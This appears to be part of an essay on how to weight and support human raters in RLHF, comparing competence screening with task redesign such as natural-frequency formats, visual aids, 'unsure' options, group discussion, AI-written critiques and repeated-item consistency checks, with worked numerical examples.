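Voters live under the laws their votes help to shape, but Bachmann and colleagues note that the people affected by an AI system are typically not the ones who label its data. Developers have usually recruited raters through crowd work sites and contractors. A rater whose weight is reduced may lose nothing, or at most some paid work. The people who lose influence are users with views similar to the rater's, who never took a test and probably don't know there was one. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that a reward model has to generalise from the raters in its data to this wider population. The fairness of a weighting scheme therefore depends mainly on how well it represents users.

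Employers may also give raters no independent say. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* quotes OpenAI's researchers as writing that they were aligning InstructGPT to their own preferences. Such raters have no stronger claim to equal weight than employees who apply a company policy. According to the paper, they could gain real authority if they were a random or representative sample of the public and the developer agreed to let them decide.

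Voters who dislike a result can campaign against it and vote again, but raters and users usually cannot see the weights, let alone appeal against them. Mill required that people could understand the grounds for unequal influence and that anyone could take the examination. A secret weight based on agreement with other raters meets neither condition. Users can at least switch to another AI system, but this helps only if it suits them better.

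Weights can also have an effect without changing the winner. In an election for a single office, extra votes make no difference unless they change who comes first. In RLHF, even a small gap in reward can have a large effect on how often the language model gives each answer. In the idealised case that Halpern and colleagues analyse, training multiplies the odds of answer A over answer B by:

exp(s × (r_A − r_B))

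Here *s* is how strongly training optimizes for reward. Suppose the model starts out giving both answers equally often and *s* is 10. If the reward gap is 0.1, the model gives A 73% of the time after training. If weighting raises the gap to 0.3, it gives A 95% of the time. A ranks first in both cases, but people who prefer B would see it 27% of the time in the first case and only 5% in the second.

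### Competence for facts, equality for values

An obvious compromise is to give competent raters more weight on facts and count everyone equally on values. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* similarly recommends separate procedures for separate qualities. Knowledgeable raters would check a medication dose, and representative raters would decide how a chatbot handles political controversy. The paper would leave tone mostly to the company, but developers could count raters equally on tone too.

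Suppose a user asks about a drug that causes serious bleeding in 1 of every 100 patients. Answer A is warm, gives the risk as 1 in 1,000 and tells the user not to worry. Answer B bluntly gives the correct figure. Numerate raters judge accuracy, and 90% of them choose B, which implies a score gap of 2.20 in B's favor under the Bradley-Terry formula. All raters judge tone, and 70% choose A, a gap of 0.85 in A's favor. The developers combine the two scores, with a weight of *w* on accuracy and 1 − *w* on tone. B wins if *w* is more than about 28%.

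The choice of *w* is a question of values, so under the compromise everyone should have an equal say. But raters can choose it sensibly only if they understand what it means to understate a risk tenfold. Someone who regards both 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000 as "tiny" may put little weight on accuracy here, and would change their mind after an explanation. The accuracy score does not help, because it measures how reliably raters can tell which figure is right and gives little indication of how much the error matters. If A had put the risk at 1 in 101, raters who could see the correct figure might have chosen B just as often.

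Judgments of tone also depend on what raters believe about the facts. "Don't worry" sounds kind to a rater who believes the risk is 1 in 1,000, but reckless to one who knows it is 1 in 100. Some of the 70% who preferred A's tone would probably change their minds if they knew the true risk. Their mistake about the risk therefore affects the tone score, in which the developers count all raters equally.

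Values can enter the accuracy score as well. Suppose B is right about the bleeding but does not mention that the drug prevents many strokes. Whether B is misleading depends on what a patient ought to know, and doctors who want patients to take the drug and patients who fear side effects may disagree about that. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) compares raters to judges, who have to apply abstract principles to particular cases. A choice between two answers doesn't show how the rater balanced the principles, and the paper finds that existing datasets leave raters too much discretion in balancing them.

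The division works best when developers can change one quality without changing the other. If a third answer gives the correct figure warmly, numerate raters can reject A for its error, and everyone can then choose between the two accurate answers, with each rater's choice counting equally. This is harder when the truth is upsetting, as with a poor prognosis, because softening the answer may also make it less clear.

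Someone then has to decide how much accuracy to trade for comfort. Conitzer and colleagues suggest asking raters to justify their rankings using a fixed list of principles, so that an AI system can learn how to score each principle and how to combine the scores. This would base *w* on raters' own judgments, including those of raters who misunderstood the risk. Bachmann and colleagues propose that people decide democratically how much weight each affected group should have, for instance through a deliberative council advised by experts. Such a council could also set *w*. Its members would learn what a tenfold error means for patients before they voted. The experts would have no extra votes, but they would still influence the decision by choosing which facts to present.

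## Can a better rating task make competence matter less?

Developers who keep all their raters can still prevent errors by changing the task. They can present a percentage in a form that more people understand, check the facts in advance or ask a narrower question. A change that helped everyone equally would improve the ratings but leave numerate raters as far ahead as before. Competence matters less only if the change gives more help to the raters who make the most mistakes.

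### Counting people instead of percentages

Psychologists have tested number formats on problems similar to the rare-disease one. In a standard version, 1% of women at a screening have breast cancer. A mammogram detects 80% of cancers but also gives a positive result for 9.6% of women without cancer. Participants are asked how likely it is that a woman with a positive result has cancer.

Natural frequencies express the same facts in numbers of people. Of 10,000 women, 100 have cancer, and 80 of those 100 test positive. 950 of the other 9,900 women also test positive. So 80 of the 1,030 women who test positive have cancer, or 7.8%.

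*Tversky and Kahneman's Cognitive Illusions* cites a meta-analysis of 35 studies in which about 24% of people solved such problems with natural frequencies, compared with 4% with probabilities. That is a large improvement, but about three-quarters still got the answer wrong even with natural frequencies. *Explaining success in Bayesian reasoning with the adaptive toolbox and expertise* reports that numerate people did substantially better than less numerate people with either format. In one experiment, less numerate people succeeded only when both the text and the numbers were as clear as possible, while numerate people coped with harder versions.

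Training may help more than changing the format alone. *On the Supposed Evidence for Libertarian Paternalism* reports that 21% of 160 gynaecologists could work out the chance of cancer from probabilities, and that 87% could after they learned to translate probabilities into natural frequencies.

Developers could also do the calculations for raters. Peters, Meilleur and Tompkins (2014), in *Numeracy and the Affordable Care Act*, recommend this for health information because even educated people find some calculations very hard. In one study, students had to calculate a baseball team's chance of winning at least one of four games against a rival it beats 10% of the time. Only 1% of the students gave the correct answer, which is 34%.

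However, no format is neutral. Peters's *Numeracy and the Perception and Communication of Risk* describes an experiment in which forensic psychologists and psychiatrists decided whether to discharge a psychiatric patient. When they read that 20 of every 100 similar patients would commit an act of violence, 41% refused to discharge the patient. When they read that such patients had a 20% chance of doing so, 21% refused. Counts of people can therefore change how a risk feels as well as how well someone understands it, so showing raters both counts and percentages would be safer.

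A note with the correct figures can also hide a flaw. A rater who has read the note may not notice that an AI answer explains a risk badly, but the user will have no note to rely on. Developers could first ask raters which answer is clearer, then show them the note and ask which is more accurate.

### Pictures and shorter tables

An icon array shows a risk as a grid of symbols, one for each person, with the affected people in another colour. Rocio Garcia-Retamero and Edward Cokely reviewed 36 publications on visual aids, with data on 27,885 people. According to the University of Oklahoma, they concluded that such aids help people with different levels of numeracy and graph literacy (the ability to read charts). But *Using Visual Aids to Improve Communication of Risks about Health* warns that people with low graph literacy may gain less, so a chart can replace the need for numeracy with a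 need for graph literacy.

How much numeracy matters also depends on the type of chart. The CDC, the US public health agency, summarises a study in which numeracy predicted how well people read line graphs and pie charts, but not icon arrays or bar charts. Participants liked icon arrays least, so developers should not choose a format based only on raters' preferences.

*The effects of numeracy and presentation format on judgments of contingency* tested directly whether a graph narrows the gap. Its 127 participants saw results for three imaginary fertilisers, either in a table or in a bar graph. Each time, 70% of the treated plants and 80% of the untreated plants bloomed, so the right answer was −1 on a scale from −10 (strongly harmful) to +10 (strongly helpful). In the hardest problem, many more plants were treated than untreated, so most of the plants that bloomed had been treated. The average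 answer to this problem was +0.98 with the table and −0.61 with the graph. The published averages and standard deviations imply that the typical error was about 5.2 points with the table and 3.7 with the graph.

Numeracy predicted the answers about equally well with the graph and the table, so the graph seems to have helped everyone without narrowing the gap between more and less numerate people. This is weak evidence about people with low numeracy, because few of them took part. About 45% of the participants answered all 11 numeracy questions correctly, and half had postgraduate degrees.

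There is better evidence that showing people less information narrows the gap between the less and more numerate. Peters, Dieckmann and colleagues (2006) asked 303 working-age adults to choose between hospitals in three experiments, later published as *Less Is More in Presenting Quality Information to Consumers* (2007). In the first, they left out less relevant facts, such as the number of general-care beds. In the second, they made the more important measure of quality easier to evaluate, rather than every measure. In the third, they gave the number of nurses per 100 patients instead of patients per nurse, so that a higher number meant better care. Each change led people to choose better hospitals, and the effects were strongest for the less numerate.

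*Addressing health literacy in patient decision aids* (McCaffery, Holmes-Rovner and colleagues, 2013), a review, reports similar evidence. In one study, after people used an aid about prostate cancer, scores on a 10-point knowledge test rose by 1.27 points among those with adequate health literacy and by 2.05 points among those with inadequate literacy. But the study had no control group, and people who start with low scores have more room to improve.

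The gap may narrow mainly when a design removes a difficult step, which would reconcile these results. Showing people only the important facts saves them from having to find those facts, while a bar graph still requires them to compare proportions. Marking a line instead of working with probabilities or years also removes a step, and it worked at every level of numeracy in the study by Woloshin and colleagues.

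### Narrower questions

Much of the advice on rating AI answers follows the same logic. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend replacing broad criteria with specific ones, such as "accurate", "complete" and "clearly written", and giving raters a rubric with examples. If developers need an overall verdict, they can tell raters which criteria matter most, for example by ranking accuracy above fluency. Ghafouri and colleagues did not test these recommendations.

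There is some evidence that narrower instructions help, since the experts hired for Multimodal RewardBench agreed more often once they had them. However, agreement can rise because everyone applies the same rule, even if the rule is a bad one.

A rubric can also draw attention away from whatever it leaves out. Peters and colleagues describe a study in which people compared two types of health plan. An overview of the main differences helped them understand the points it covered, but they understood the other points less well, especially if they were less numerate. Similarly, a rater asked to score accuracy, tone and length might overlook a dangerous omission.

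Separate scores for accuracy and tone work best if developers establish the facts before raters judge tone. In the earlier example of the drug that causes bleeding, some raters liked the tone of "don't worry" because they believed the risk was 1 in 1,000. If developers showed them the true figure, 1 in 100, before asking about tone, their choices would no longer depend on that mistake.

An "unsure" option removes guesses. Suppose 60 of 100 raters understand a comparison, and 48 of those 60 choose B. The other 40 guess. If everyone has to choose, B gets about 68 votes, and a Bradley-Terry model estimates a reward gap of 0.75. If the 40 click "unsure", B gets 80% of the remaining votes and the estimate rises to 1.39.

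An "unsure" option works only for raters who know they are guessing. Someone who confidently misreads the disease statistics will not click it, and less numerate people tend to be overconfident. Visual aids may help here too. Garcia-Retamero, Cokely and Hoffrage (2015), in *Visual aids improve diagnostic inferences and metacognitive judgment calibration*, found that they helped 108 patients judge the accuracy of their own inferences about medical tests.

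An "unsure" option can also change whose views count. In the earlier screening example, half of group X and a tenth of group Y failed a test. If the same people clicked "unsure", support for A would again fall from 50.4% to 47.4%. But their answers would be missing from only one comparison, and the developers would know which raters to ask again with a better explanation.

More time should help raters who are rushing, since Peters and colleagues note that people rely more on their feelings under time pressure. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend pay that does not penalise careful work. More time is less likely to help a rater who does not realise that the rarity of a disease matters.

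### Talking it over

Another rater might supply the missing idea. Suppose three raters are each right 60% of the time and make mistakes independently. A majority vote is right 64.8% of the time. If they talk first, and anyone with the right answer can convince the others, the group fails only when all three are wrong, so it is right 93.6% of the time. If they instead follow the most confident rater, and that rater is no more accurate than the others, the group is right 60% of the time.

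The better result after discussion is plausible for the disease question, because one rater can show the others the counts of people. Raters can't prove a preference for a warm answer this way, and discussion might only pressure a minority into agreeing. Raters' votes are also no longer independent once they have talked, so a method that counts three such votes separately will overstate the certainty of the result. Developers could keep both the private choice made before discussion and the choice made after it, and use discussion mainly for questions of fact.

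### Help from an AI critic

A language model can point out errors without the cost of a second rater, but its critique may be wrong even when it favours the right answer. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared critiques by AI judges with human critiques of the same answers. When the AI judge picked the answer that people preferred, its critique was flawed 26% of the time for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Gemini 2.5 Pro also decided whether each critique, including its own, matched the human one, and some of the critiques it rejected may have raised valid points that the human critic missed. Newer models may do better.

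In one example, an AI judge chose the better of two accounts of the French Revolution but described both as factually correct. The human critic had found historical inaccuracies in the worse account. A rater who trusted the AI critique would have chosen the right answer without learning what was wrong with the other one.

Wang and colleagues did not show these critiques to raters, but a simple calculation illustrates the trade-off. Suppose a rater alone is right 60% of the time and an AI critic is right 85% of the time. If a rater who sees the critique adopts the critic's verdict in 80% of comparisons and otherwise judges as before, the rater's accuracy rises to 80%. The table shows the results when several such raters vote on each comparison.

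| Raters per comparison | Majority right without critique | Majority right when all see the same critique |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 80% |
| 3 | 65% | 84% |
| 25 | 85% | 85% |
| 101 | 98% | 85% |

The critique helps a lot when there are few raters, as in most preference datasets. With many raters it does harm, because they all repeat the critic's mistakes. The middle column is optimistic because it is based on the assumption that unassisted raters make independent mistakes. If most of them ignore how rare a disease is, adding more votes won't correct the error, but a good critique could.

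A dataset with one rater per comparison is also vulnerable to the critic's biases. If the critic tends to favour long answers, this tendency will affect all the ratings, and the reward model will learn it. The risk is greatest for tone, where a rater who adopts the critic's view replaces their own preference with the model's. In another of Wang and colleagues' examples, an AI judge preferred an upbeat message to a friend who had lost his job, while the human critic thought the message dismissed the friend's feelings.

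Developers could therefore record each rater's choice before showing the critique, and include a few deliberately wrong critiques to measure how often raters defer to them. They could also give raters evidence to check instead of a verdict, such as the search results and code output that raters used for Skywork-Reward-V2.

Asking raters to write critiques also helps. Wang and colleagues trained two AI judges to match the main points of human critiques as well as the human choices, and both became more accurate than the same models trained on choices alone. Written reasons are expensive, but they can expose a misunderstanding that the choice alone would not reveal, such as when a rater picks the 95% answer and writes "gives the correct risk."

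### Finding the questions that need work

Ghafouri and colleagues found inconsistent ratings in PRISM and PluriHarms. To identify which raters and questions cause the inconsistency, they propose including repeated items in ordinary rating work. Their protocol has three tiers.

| Tier | What raters do | Extra work | Detects | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Judge 5–8% of their items twice | 5–10% | Raters who answer almost at random | Faulty questions and stable mistakes |
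| 2 | Also judge reworded versions of 10–15% of items | 15–25% | Questions where the wording changes the answer | Raters who consistently read the criteria differently |
| 3 | Repeat 20–30% of items after one or two weeks, and judge both wordings; 10–20 raters also give interviews | 50% or more | Different readings of the criteria, including between social groups | Some mistakes that all groups share |

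In the first tier, at least 20 other items should separate a repeat from the original, and each rater needs at least 15 to 20 repeats. If 5 to 8% of items are repeats, each rater has to judge roughly 190 to 400 items. MultiPref's raters averaged about 184 judgments each, which would have included only 9 to 15 repeats at that rate.

Even 20 repeated questions give only a rough measure of consistency. If developers flagged anyone who matched their first answer on fewer than 14 of the 20, they would catch 94% of raters who toss a coin, but also flag 47% of raters like the careful but wavering one described earlier, who picks the answer she favours 80% of the time. With 100 repeated questions and a cut-off of 60, they would catch 97% of the coin-tossers and flag only about 4% of the careful raters. The rater who always prefers the longer answer would pass both tests.

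Ghafouri and colleagues estimate the cost for 10,000 items at 50 cents each, with five raters judging 2,000 items apiece. Repeating 5% of the items adds 500 ratings, or $250. For the second tier, they calculate a total increase of 7 to 10%, below their general estimate of 15 to 25%. They get the lower figure by assuming that comparing two wordings across raters needs no extra ratings. But each item in this example has only one rater, so the second wording would need another rating. Doing this for 1,000 items would add another $500 and bring the total increase to at least 15%.

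They also allow two to four hours of skilled work to write 1,000 reworded pairs, which is 7 to 14 seconds per pair. At two minutes each, the pairs would take about 33 hours. They need careful writing because rewording can easily change the question. Ghafouri and colleagues accept "Does this response assist the user effectively?" as a rewording of "Is this response helpful?", but reject "accurate and complete" as a rewording of "accurate".

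### Redesign or screening?

A numeracy test takes each rater about five minutes, and they take it only once. Redesigning the task takes longer because someone has to prepare each comparison. In the earlier hypothetical dataset, 5% of comparisons depended on a number, which would be 500 out of 10,000. If writing and checking a note for each took five minutes, the total would be about 42 hours, compared with 17 hours to test 200 applicants.

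Screening could also remove slightly more errors from those 500 comparisons than a note would. In that example, numerate raters were right on 90% of them and the others on 60%, for an average of 75% if the groups are the same size. Hiring only numerate raters would raise the average to 90%. A note that brought the less numerate raters up to 85% and left the others unchanged would raise it to 87.5%.

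But screening would also remove half the raters from the other 9,500 comparisons, where they were just as accurate as everyone else. Redesigning the task keeps these raters, and also their values in comparisons that involve both facts and values, such as how cautious an answer about a small risk should be. Developers could instead send only the purely numerical questions to numerate raters, which would achieve the 90% without excluding anyone from the other comparisons.

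Developers can test whether a note narrows the gap. They could plant an error in one answer, show the note to a random half of the raters, and see whether it helps the less numerate more. If the note raised less numerate raters' accuracy from 60% to 85% and left numerate raters at 90%, about 280 raters judging one comparison each would give an 80% chance of detecting that difference in its effect. If it raised less numerate raters' accuracy only to 70%, the same chance would require about 2,000 raters.
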